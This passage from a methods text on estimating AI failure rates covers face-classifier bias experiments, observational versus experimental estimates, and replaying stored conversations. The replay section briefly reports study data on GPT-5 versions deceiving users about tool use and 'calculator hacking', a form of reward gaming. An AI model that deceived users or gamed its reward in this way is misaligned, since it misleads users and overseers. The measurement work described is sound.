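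However, these are raw rates, and the groups differ in more than skin tone. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out that almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, and very few of the men have long hair. Suppose a classifier misjudges 30% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, it will misjudge 24.4% of the dark-skinned women and 4.8% of the light-skinned women, a gap of nearly 20 points that comes entirely from hair length.

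A regression could adjust for hair length, but the overlap problem recurs because the portraits contain too few light-skinned women with short hair for a reliable comparison.

### A thousand grids of synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated the missing combinations with StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 random faces, paid people to rate them, then worked out how to change the numbers to alter one attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they adjusted each change to affect the other attributes as little as possible.

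The researchers generated eight faces from each of 1,000 starting points, combining skin tone (pale or dark), hair length (short or medium) and gender in every possible way. Five people rated every face on each of eight attributes, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake it looked. The researchers used these ratings, rather than the generator's settings, to assign each face to a gender and a cell. They discarded faces that looked fake or fell between two levels, keeping 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers, since the portraits show only adults, and compared the remaining 5,335 faces with the portraits.

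They tested two classifiers of their own, trained on different public collections of photographs. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, the pattern was different:

| Factor | Portraits | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More failures on women | More failures on women |
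| Skin tone | More failures on dark skin, mainly among women | No consistent effect |
| Hair length | Too few faces in some cells | More failures on short-haired women, little effect among men |
| Age and facial hair | Not compared | Both affect failures |

Balakrishnan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the synthetic results, with 17 variables for the levels of seven attributes. In their chart of coefficients, which runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in log-odds, facial hair has the largest, followed by gender, hair length and makeup, and skin tone has the smallest. Each level has its own coefficient, and the fitting method should make the two for a two-level attribute roughly equal and opposite. Changing the level therefore shifts the log-odds by about twice the height of a bar, so a bar of 0.5 would mean an odds ratio of about 2.7 between the two levels.

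The two methods lead to different fixes for the classifiers. Results from the portraits suggest training on more dark-skinned women, whereas results from the experiment suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and teenagers.

### How far this was an experiment

StyleGAN2 offers less control than the simulator, where the testers could switch on rain and change nothing else. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, StyleGAN2 often added a beard too, which probably made those men easier to classify. They suspect this is why longer hair did not increase failures among men. The regression was meant to remove such side effects, so it needed the same assumptions as a regression on a log, including a complete list of confounders, but the correlations it had to correct were much weaker than those in the portraits.

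Adjusting for the beard is reasonable here, even though the change in hair length caused it, because the beard is an artifact of the generator. It is not part of the effect of interest, as the wet lens was in the rain example.

The program tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, a side effect that bears directly on the main conclusion. A classifier that has learned to associate earrings with women would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The regression could not adjust for earrings because nobody had rated them.

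Discarding faces also weakened the design. If the cut from 8,000 faces to 5,713 had been random, only about 7% of the grids would have kept all eight faces. The cut was not random, because the researchers removed faces whose gender people found ambiguous. Classifiers are probably more likely to misclassify many of the same faces. If dark-skinned women with short hair were ambiguous more often than light-skinned women with short hair, removing the ambiguous faces would make the two groups' error rates look more alike.

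The near-zero coefficient for skin tone is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores skin tone than it seems, because the regression has no interactions. Suppose a classifier treats dark skin as a sign of a man. Dark skin might then raise the failure rate from 10% to 14% among women and lower it from 14% to 10% among men. The main effect would be zero, although the classifier depends on skin tone. The cell-by-cell comparison is more convincing, since it found no significant difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned women with long hair, for example.

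That comparison can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the 5,335 faces were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 670. At a failure rate of 10%, the 95% interval for the difference between two cells would extend about 3 percentage points either way, so the comparison could miss an effect of 2 points but not one of 20.

StyleGAN2 learned from photographs mostly of white people, so its dark-skinned women may differ from real African women in more than hair. The researchers did not run the commercial systems, because companies can change them without notice, which would prevent others from repeating the test. Their own classifiers reproduced the pattern on the portraits, but the same pattern can have different causes in different systems. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which sells face-analysis software, so independent work on the question is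 especially useful.

Muthukumar (2019), in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed only the skin tone in existing images rather than using generated faces. She presents the results, from one open-source classifier, as initial evidence that skin type alone does not cause the accuracy gap. This supports the conclusion about skin tone. The role of hair is less certain, because related tests on photographs cropped to exclude the hair did not identify hair length as the cause either. Another possible cause is differences in facial structure, which neither skin tone nor hair length captures.

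### What the portraits measure

The gap in the portraits is real whatever caused it. A misclassification affects a dark-skinned woman with short hair in the same way whether her skin or her hair caused it. A company that wants to know how often its classifier will fail on dark-skinned women among its customers needs the raw failure rate for that group, and adjusting for hair would give the wrong answer. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that observational data are useful for measuring unequal outcomes within the population tested.

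But the figure applies only to people like those in the portraits. Middle-aged African and Nordic politicians are a poor sample of American job applicants, for instance. In the invented example, if only 30% of the dark-skinned women among the customers had short hair, that group's failure rate would fall from 24.4% to 10.4% with the same classifier.

The comparison is also narrower than one between experiment and regression, because Balakrishnan and colleagues' observational results were unadjusted failure rates by gender and skin tone. They showed that these rates were misleading about the cause, but did not show that a careful regression on a more varied set of photographs would also have been misleading.

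### Later work on faces

Three of the later studies concern face recognition, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It can fail by rejecting a true match or by accepting a false one.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), two of whom were on the 2020 team, reported an experiment on this task in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They started with 100 random faces and generated a male and a female version of each in three racial groups (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied pose, lighting, expression and age, which gave 10,200 images. They paired these into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people, and nine people judged every pair.

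Pose and expression affected the three recognition models more than age and lighting did. All three had their lowest error rates on white men and women, and one was notably worse on Black women when the pose changed. So an experiment can still find that a protected attribute affects error rates. This result does not contradict the one from 2020, because the task is different and "race" here includes facial structure as well as skin tone.

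The experiment also has weaknesses. Liang and colleagues used a classifier to label 100,000 images for race and gender, although in 2020 the team had avoided labelling the generator's training examples this way because the classifier's biases would leak into the faces. All the pairs also come from 100 starting faces, so they carry less information than 48,000 independent pairs would.

*Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (Atzori, Fenu and Marras, 2022) is an observational study that relates the errors of ten face recognition models on existing photographs to more than 20 characteristics, such as makeup, head position and blur. Differences for gender or ethnicity alone often disappeared or reversed for combinations of the two. Commercial software labelled many of the characteristics. If it detects makeup or beards less reliably in some groups, the regression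 will give wrong estimates of how much those characteristics explain.

Researchers can also match real photographs after they have been collected. Face recognition is commonly found to be less accurate for women than for men. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta (2023) compared women and men using only images in which hairstyles covered similar parts of the face, and most of the gap disappeared for both African Americans and Caucasians. This method is still observational, but it doesn't require a generator, and it shows that a log can support a better answer when it contains enough comparable cases.

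Confounding can hide a difference as well as create one. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They measured how well descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person" fit 18,000 synthetic face images from Liang and colleagues' generator work, then repeated the analysis on two collections of real photographs. In the synthetic images, groups defined by race and gender were clearly separate. Black women stood out, with perceived competence falling steeply with age. In the real photographs, the groups overlapped and the trends were faint or absent.

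Hausladen and colleagues attribute the difference to expression, lighting and pose, which were uncontrolled in the photographs. Smiling changed CLIP's judgements more than age did. Some of the blurring may be ordinary noise, since CLIP's judgements scatter more across varied photographs than across faces that share an expression and pose. The study measured associations rather than failures, so it shows that the two methods can disagree but not which better predicts errors in use.

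Flaws in a generator can be mistaken for flaws in the system being tested, so testers need a way to tell them apart. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) reports tests of five programs that detect artificial faces. Several attributes had significant effects even after correction for 250 comparisons, but the pattern varied between detectors. The paper interprets this variation as evidence that the biases did not come from the generators, because every detector was tested on the same images. The check is useful but not conclusive, because two detectors may respond differently to the same flaw.

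For gender classifiers, there is fairly good evidence that skin tone alone does not explain the gap in the portraits, but the evidence on whether hair explains it is mixed. A stronger test would cross skin tone, hair length and facial structure, hold earrings and makeup constant, and include the current versions of the commercial systems.

### Job training and Facebook advertising

In economics, LaLonde (1986), *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, compared experimental and regression estimates for an American programme of the 1970s that gave temporary jobs to people with poor employment records. A lottery decided which applicants got in, and the experiment showed that the programme raised men's later earnings by $886 a year. LaLonde then replaced the lottery's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard regression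 methods of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many had the wrong sign. Some passed the usual statistical checks but still did not match the experimental result.

The job-training example from Słoczyński, mentioned earlier, uses a later subset of these men for whom more of the earnings history is known. Angrist and Pischke's textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009) gives the estimates for this subset:

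| Comparison group | Adjusted for | Estimated effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery control group | Nothing | $1,794 |
| Survey respondents | Nothing | −$8,498 |
| Survey respondents | Age, schooling and other personal details | −$3,437 |
| Survey respondents | The same, plus two years of past earnings | $794 |

Adjustment reduced the error from more than $10,000 to $1,000. The trial's 95% margin is about $1,250 either way, so the remaining $1,000 may be due to chance. But an analyst without the earnings records would have concluded that the training lowered people's earnings by thousands of dollars a year.

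Online advertising offers far more data. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined 15 randomised experiments at Facebook with about 500 million observations. It compared the experimental results with estimates from observational methods, which compare users who saw an advertisement with similar users who did not. In half of the studies, every observational method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three or more.

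One possible reply is that the analysts lacked the right variables. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) addressed it in *Close Enough?*, with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features per user. They tried matching, and a newer method called double machine learning, which uses flexible models to adjust for many variables at once. The median increases due to advertising were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
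|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method estimated the median effect on late steps at nearly five times the experimental figure. Facebook's software shows advertisements to people it predicts will respond, and the recorded features did not fully capture how it selected them.

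### What carries over to AI systems

Selection can bias estimates for AI systems as it did for advertisements, but the errors need not be the same size. There is no reason to expect the estimated effect of rain on a car to be wrong by a factor of five because the estimated effect of an advertisement was. Facebook's software, like the safety drivers who judge a storm by eye, used information about the likely outcome that the analyst lacked. An engineer who sends difficult requests to a stronger model creates the same problem if the log does not record why.

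In evaluation records, the counterpart to earnings history is a task's past results, such as whether earlier models solved it. These probably predict failure better than the task's length or subject does. Where such results exist, analysts should adjust for them first, as long as the condition under study did not affect those earlier runs.

Observational studies of AI systems also have advantages over studies of job seekers and Facebook users. For example, an operator may be able to read the rule that assigned the condition. If a router sends every prompt above 2,000 words to one model and the rest to another, prompt length is the only confounder in that choice, and the log records it. But the two models then have no overlap in prompt length, so the analyst can compare them only near the cutoff.

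A tester can often repeat the same input under both conditions, for example by asking a language model the same question about a clean file and about a scan. Studies of training programmes cannot do this, because a person cannot both attend a programme and stay away from it. When inputs are stored and can be replayed, comparing an observational estimate with an experiment may therefore take very little effort. The comparison is harder for vehicles on public roads and for agents whose actions change the world around them.

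### Refuting a log is easier than confirming it

An operator with a large log might run a small experiment as a check and trust the log everywhere if the two agree. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove that this reasoning has a limit. They define the bias of an observational estimate at each value x of the recorded conditions:

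bias at x = true effect at x − effect estimated from the log at x

An experiment can show that the bias exceeds some tolerance. If the estimated effect of rain is 1 point from the log and 7 points from a large experiment, the log estimate is wrong. Fawkes and colleagues call this falsification. They prove that no statistical test can achieve validation, which would mean showing that the bias stays within the tolerance at every x, without further assumptions. Any test with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a biased estimate also has at most a 5% chance of approving a good one, however many runs it uses.

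The proof depends on narrow spikes in the failure rate. Suppose rainfall varies between 0 and 50 millimetres an hour, and 1,000 experimental runs at random intensities agree with the log. The car might still fail badly between 7.00 and 7.01 millimetres an hour, because there is about an 82% chance that none of the runs fell in that band. With 10,000 runs, the chance of missing a band one tenth as wide would be the same. For every situation in which the log is right, there is another that differs only in such a spike, and nobody could tell the two apart from the data.

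The same holds for measures of hidden confounding. An experiment can establish a minimum amount of hidden confounding in a log but not a useful maximum, so the confounding may be large even when the minimum is low.

An analyst can rule out an implausible spike at exactly 7.00 millimetres by assuming that the bias changes smoothly. Fawkes and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves, which also lets them combine experimental and observational data. In a simulation that satisfied their assumptions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time. Smoothness is also a riskier assumption for machine-learning systems than for medicines or advertisements, given the warning in the Pentagon's guidebook about abrupt changes in output.

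The theorem applies to guarantees at every value of a condition measured on a continuous scale. An operator can still validate an average or a small number of cells. In the rain example, the log puts the effect of rain at night at 7 points. If the log is right, testers would need about 2,200 wet and 2,200 dry runs at night to have an 80% chance of confirming that the true effect is within 2 points of that figure. Those runs alone would estimate the effect with a margin of under 2 points, so testers would hardly need the log for that cell. The log would be more useful for cells they did not test, but its agreement with the tests at night does not show that it is right about the day.

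## Combining logs with new experiments

An experiment can measure the failure rate in each cell, and a log can show how often each cell occurs in use. Together they give the failure rate in the field:

field failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)

The perception system in the simulator failed in 1% of runs on dry days, 2% on rainy days, 2% on dry nights and 9% on rainy nights, a plain average of 3.5%. In the town where rain falls mostly at night, these cells make up 70%, 5%, 5% and 20% of use, so the field rate is

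0.70 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 9 = 2.7%

For this, the operator needs only a count of how often each condition occurs, not failure records. Mistakes in the count affect the estimated failure rate. If rainy nights were 25% of use and dry days 65%, the rate would be 3.1%.

The calculation assumes that the system fails as often on simulated rainy nights as on real ones. If the log also records failures, the operator can check this by comparing the two rates for combinations of conditions with many log entries. If the system fails on 12% of real rainy nights and the simulated rate is lower, either the simulator is too easy or real roads have a condition that the testers left out.

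### Predicting the failure rate at a new site

Suppose the company expands to a town where it rains mainly by day. Dry days make up 20% of use there, rainy days 70%, and dry and rainy nights 5% each. If the rate in each cell stays the same, the system will fail in 2.15% of runs. Models fitted to the first town's log give these predictions:

| Model fitted to the old log | Predicted rate at the new site |
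|---|---|
| Linear regression, no interaction | 4.0% |
| Logistic regression, no interaction | 2.8% |
| Either regression with the interaction | 2.15% |

The linear regression without an interaction term estimated the failure rate on rainy days at 4.6% instead of 2%. This error hardly mattered in a town where rainy days accounted for 5% of use.

With the interaction, the regression returns the four observed cell rates, so its prediction is right in this example. In practice the prediction would be imprecise, because rainy days contribute 1.4 of the 2.15 percentage points and the log has only ten failures in that cell. The 95% interval for the new site's rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.0%.

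Testers could add 2,000 new runs on rainy days to the 500 in the log, which would cut the margin of error from about 0.9 points to 0.4. The log already covers dry days well, so new dry-day runs would add little. An experiment that ignored the log and spread 4,000 runs equally over the four cells would have a margin of 0.6 points. Before pooling old and new runs, the testers should check that the rates agree, because the software may have changed since the log was made.

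### Models of the operating domain

A real system has far more than four cells, and engineers have to work out how often each one occurs. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes such a domain with an ontology (a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties) and assigns a probability to every combination. Its main example is a driverless train, whose domain includes track curvature, signals, weather and vehicles at crossings.

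He illustrates why the probabilities matter with a classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and weighting the two accuracies by that ratio gives 90.7%. Combinatorial tests have the same weakness unless their results are reweighted.

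Nobody could write down a probability for every combination by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller for the distribution of each property separately, such as how often the wind is strong, and for functions describing how one property depends on another. An algorithm turns these into a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of a combination from simpler conditional probabilities.

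Dependencies between conditions can change the estimated failure rate. In the first town, a quarter of the runs are in rain and a quarter are at night. A modeller who treated rain and night as independent would put rainy nights at 6% of runs instead of 20%, and would calculate a field failure rate of 1.9% instead of 2.7%.

Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the domain until all cases in a class are likely to have the same failure rate. He admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. The rule also requires some knowledge of what makes the system fail, which the tests are supposed to provide, so a modeller will probably have to revise the classes as results come in.

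An analyst can apply such a model to existing tests by assigning each test to its class and weighting it by how common the class is in the domain relative to the tests. Every class that matters needs some test data, and Wiesbrock warns that the weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. For example, rainy days are 5% of the old log but 70% of the new town's use, so each rainy-day run gets a weight of 14. One extra failure on a rainy day then moves the estimate as much as 14 failures with a weight of 1 would.

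Even a correct average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate in one cell. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average roughly meets the limit, but the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. He concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately.

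Direct testing could not prove a rate that low. His sample-size formula gives about 3 billion representative tests, even if the true rate were half the limit and the testers accepted a 5% risk of either kind of error. He recommends combining the method with simulation. He models the train's domain in detail but reports no failure rates for a train. His evidence that even rough probabilities beat combinatorial selection comes from an earlier, simpler experiment by his group.

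Recorded data can also define the boundary of the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function on each recorded combination of conditions. It equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new combination x, they combine the functions into one score:

affinity of x = 1 − (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) × ... × (1 − aN)

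Here a1 to aN are the values of the N functions at x. The combination counts as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold, which they set using held-out data. They tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case.

This boundary is useful as a check for overlap. Suppose a log contains rain only at night. Separate limits for rainfall and time of day would admit a rainy afternoon, since both values occur in the log. The method of Christensen and colleagues would probably exclude it, because no recorded point is nearby. The boundary cannot supply the weights for a field failure rate, because recording the same combination a thousand times does not change it.

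### Replaying stored inputs

With software, testers can often fill in combinations of conditions missing from the logs by running stored inputs again under a different condition. For example, the document assistant could answer last month's questions from scans instead of clean files. This requires some computing time and grading the new answers. If the questions are a random sample of real use, they already occur in the right proportions.

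Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on ChatGPT traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They kept each stored conversation up to a randomly chosen user message, deleted the rest and had the next version write the reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After that version was released, they graded its real traffic in the same way and compared the misbehaviour rates.

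Replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. For the categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The difficult prompts are real past conversations that had led to misbehaviour, so they are unrepresentative.

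The predicted rates were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay unchanged from the previous version. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Replay therefore seems most useful for spotting large changes.

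The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large discrepancy had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Using conversations from an older version would alone have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

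Before testing a new system on stored inputs, any operator can replay those inputs through the current system. If the current system fails at a different rate in the replay than it did in use, a replay of the new system is also likely to give the wrong failure rate.

#### When replay fails

A user's next message depends on the model's reply. Suppose the old model used the wrong year's accounts and the user wrote back, "No, I meant 2024." If the new model uses the right year, the stored message no longer makes sense. Williams and colleagues avoid this by replaying only one reply, so they measure failures per reply rather than whether the whole conversation succeeded. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may not hold for agents, where an early mistake can ruin hundreds of later steps.

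Live environments also make tasks hard to replay. An agent that books flights cannot repeat last month's task because the seats and prices have changed, and a replay might make a second real booking. Testers can restore a software repository from a snapshot, but they would have to simulate the airline's booking system. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools, even for agents used inside OpenAI, but still regard simulating tools realistically as a central difficulty.

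Replay can also introduce confounding if only one side of the comparison is new. If a tester runs a new prompt format today and compares it with last year's log of the old one, an updated model or a stricter grader may account for the difference. Running both formats today avoids this problem. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, any comparison with that model has to use its old results.

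Outsiders usually have no private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had seen little reason to expect this to work, because people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive topics and chatbot use has changed over the years. Predictions from WildChat were less accurate than those from private traffic but still informative.

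### When users choose the model

Replay shows what each model would have written, but sometimes only users can judge whether the result is good enough. If they also choose the model, their judgements in the log are confounded. Suppose half the readers of a summarising service want brevity and half want detail, and they reject these shares of the summaries:

| | Model A (short summaries) | Model B (long summaries) |
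|---|---|---|
| Readers who want brevity | 10% | 40% |
| Readers who want detail | 60% | 30% |
| All readers | 35% | 35% |

If nine in ten readers choose the model that suits them, the log will show a rejection rate of 15% for A and 31% for B. A looks twice as good, although the two would have the same rejection rate if every reader had to use the same model. The log does not record readers' tastes, so a regression cannot adjust for them.

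Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to combine such a log with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and with replay of every model on stored inputs. Their theorem splits the problem into what a model writes and how users score it:

expected score of a model on an input = average, over the outputs the model produces in replay, of the score that users in the experiment would give them

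Replay produces the outputs, and the experiment provides the scoring rule, which is the average score for a given input and output when users did not choose the model. Neither part uses the log, so confounding in the log does not bias the result.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The experimenters assign models at random.
- Replay produces the same kinds of output as live use, and the experiment includes outputs of those kinds.
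- A score means the same thing in the log, in the experiment and in later use.
- The model affects the score only through its output. This fails if users mark a model down for being slow or up for its famous name.
- A user's unrecorded traits do not affect the output once the input and the model are fixed. This limits the theorem to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's later messages shape what the model writes.
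- For an average over all inputs, the experiment's inputs come from the population of interest.

Random assignment alone lets the analyst estimate and compare the average scores of the models in the experiment, using each model's mean score. Replay is still valuable because it makes better use of a small number of scores. With 20 models and 20 randomised scores, each mean would be based on about one score. A common scoring rule lets the analyst use a score for one model's summary when estimating the averages of all the others.

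The log can then make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods on 48 difficult news articles, each summarised by 20 systems. They measured how much score a user would lose by following the method's choice of system for each article instead of using the best one. The table gives the extra loss relative to the best method, averaged over 48 settings, and the typical error in estimating each system's average score on a scale from 0 to 1:

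| Method | Use of the log | Extra loss | Error in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| Log only | Takes all scores from it | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Representation | Takes descriptive features of the outputs from it, but no scores | 77.6% | 0.020 |
| Grounded | Starts from its predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% | not given |
| CVCI | Pools it with the experiment, using a weight tested on held-back experimental scores | 4.8% | 0.048 |
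| CVCI-Residual | Starts from its predictions and fits a correction to both sources | 24.0% | not given |

The best method depends on the question. The representation method was the worst at choosing a system for each article but the best, of the four with published figures, at estimating a system's average score, which is what someone measuring a failure rate needs. CVCI had the smallest loss overall, but its error in the averages matches the log-only method's at every experiment size, which suggests that it gave nearly all the weight to the log.

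Log-only estimates did well when randomised scores were scarce. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised scores, the log-only method had a loss of 0.0128 and the experiment-only method had a loss of 0.0170. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment-only method was slightly better, at 0.0121. These gaps are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its loss with 20 scores was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 log records and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. This difference is probably due to chance, because each repetition left only about ten articles for testing.

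Jin and Syrgkanis also changed the scoring so that each type of user cared almost entirely about one quality, such as accuracy or brevity, and gave high scores only to nearly perfect summaries. The log-only method's average loss rose from 0.0125 to 0.048, while the experiment-only method's rose from 0.0147 to 0.038, so the log-only method became the worse of the two. A likely reason is that users with similar tastes rate a summary similarly whichever model they prefer, so which users chose which model matters much more when tastes differ. The changed scoring is also closer to a pass-or-fail judgement, so it is more relevant to failure rates.

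A larger experiment can correct the log-only averages. For each system, the analyst subtracts the predictions from the randomised scores and adds the average difference to the estimate. With 800 randomised scores, this reduced the log-only error from 0.048 to 0.031. The correction is itself noisy, so it barely helped with 100 scores and made the experiment-only estimates worse at every size.

These results are a guide to how the methods behave, but they do not come from a real service. The summaries were real, but a language model scored them. Jin and Syrgkanis created the "users", the log and the experiment by resampling the stored results under rules they chose. They advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

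### Re-examining existing evaluation results

Many teams have old results and a limited budget for new runs. To find out what the old results support, they can state the question, count the runs for each combination of conditions, look for conditions whose effects they cannot separate, fit models with and without interactions, and test how much the answer depends on their assumptions. They can then choose the new runs that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

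Suppose a company's failure rate on long coding tasks fell from 60% to 30% when it moved from model A in an old harness to model B in a new one. Some customers still use model A in the old harness, and the team wants to know how much the new harness would reduce their failures on long tasks. Asking only whether the new harness is better would leave the team unsure which combinations of model, harness and task length it needs data on.

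The team then counts its runs:

| Model | Harness | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 40 of 200 failed (20%) | 120 of 200 failed (60%) |
| A | New | 20 of 200 failed (10%) | No runs |
| B | Old | No runs | No runs |
| B | New | No runs | 60 of 200 failed (30%) |

Four of the eight cells are empty, including the one needed to answer the question. By the time model B came out, the short tasks had become too easy to be worth running, which is a typical reason for such gaps.

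The table should list every condition that differed between the runs, including who ran them. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that in military procurement, contractors, development testers and operational testers have different aims and test at different levels of realism. If the contractor tested only in good weather and everyone else tested only in bad weather, an analyst can't separate the effect of the weather from that of the contractor's easier tests.

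In the company's results, every run that combines the new harness with long tasks also uses model B, so model B is aliased with the interaction between harness and task length. Some software drops one of the two terms with little warning, so the team should check the table for aliasing before fitting anything.

The team can still fit a linear and a logistic regression without interactions. Both reproduce the four filled cells perfectly, but they disagree about the empty ones:

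| Empty cell | Linear prediction | Logistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, new harness, long tasks | 50% | 40% |
| B, old harness, long tasks | 40% | 49% |
| B, new harness, short tasks | −10% | 7% |
| B, old harness, short tasks | 0% | 14% |

The new harness would lower model A's failure rate on long tasks by 10 percentage points under the linear model and by 20 under the logistic model. The linear model must be wrong, because it also predicts an impossible failure rate of −10%. The logistic model could be wrong too, because the harness might affect the odds of failure differently on long tasks than on short ones.

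Next, the team tests how much the answer depends on its assumptions. If the new harness has no effect on long tasks, model A will still fail on 60% of them, and if the harness explains the whole improvement, model A will fail on 30%. The old results are consistent with any rate in between, and with rates outside that range if one of the two changes did harm. The team should also check whether both models had the same long tasks. If model B's tasks were easier by enough to lower its failure rate by 10 points, the model and the harness together account for only the other 20 points.

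The best new experiment is 200 runs of model A in the new harness on long tasks, which gives about an 80% chance of telling a 40% failure rate from a 50% one. The team should mix in about 100 repeats of model A in the old harness, on the same tasks and in random order, to check that the old rate of 60% still holds. If the tasks run in a restorable environment, all these runs are replays and may take only a few hours. The two regressions disagree most about model B on short tasks, but testing that combination would not help the customers who use model A.

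Suppose model A fails in 90 of the 200 new runs (45%) and still fails in 60% of the repeats. The new harness then lowers its failure rate on long tasks by about 15 points, plus or minus about 9, and the team can decide whether that justifies moving the customers. The other 15 points of the original improvement came from changing the model within the new harness. The harness may affect model B more or less than model A. If the team later finds that model B fails on 55% of long tasks in the old harness, then the new harness lowers model B's failure rate by 25 points, and changing the model while keeping the old harness would have lowered the failure rate by only 5.
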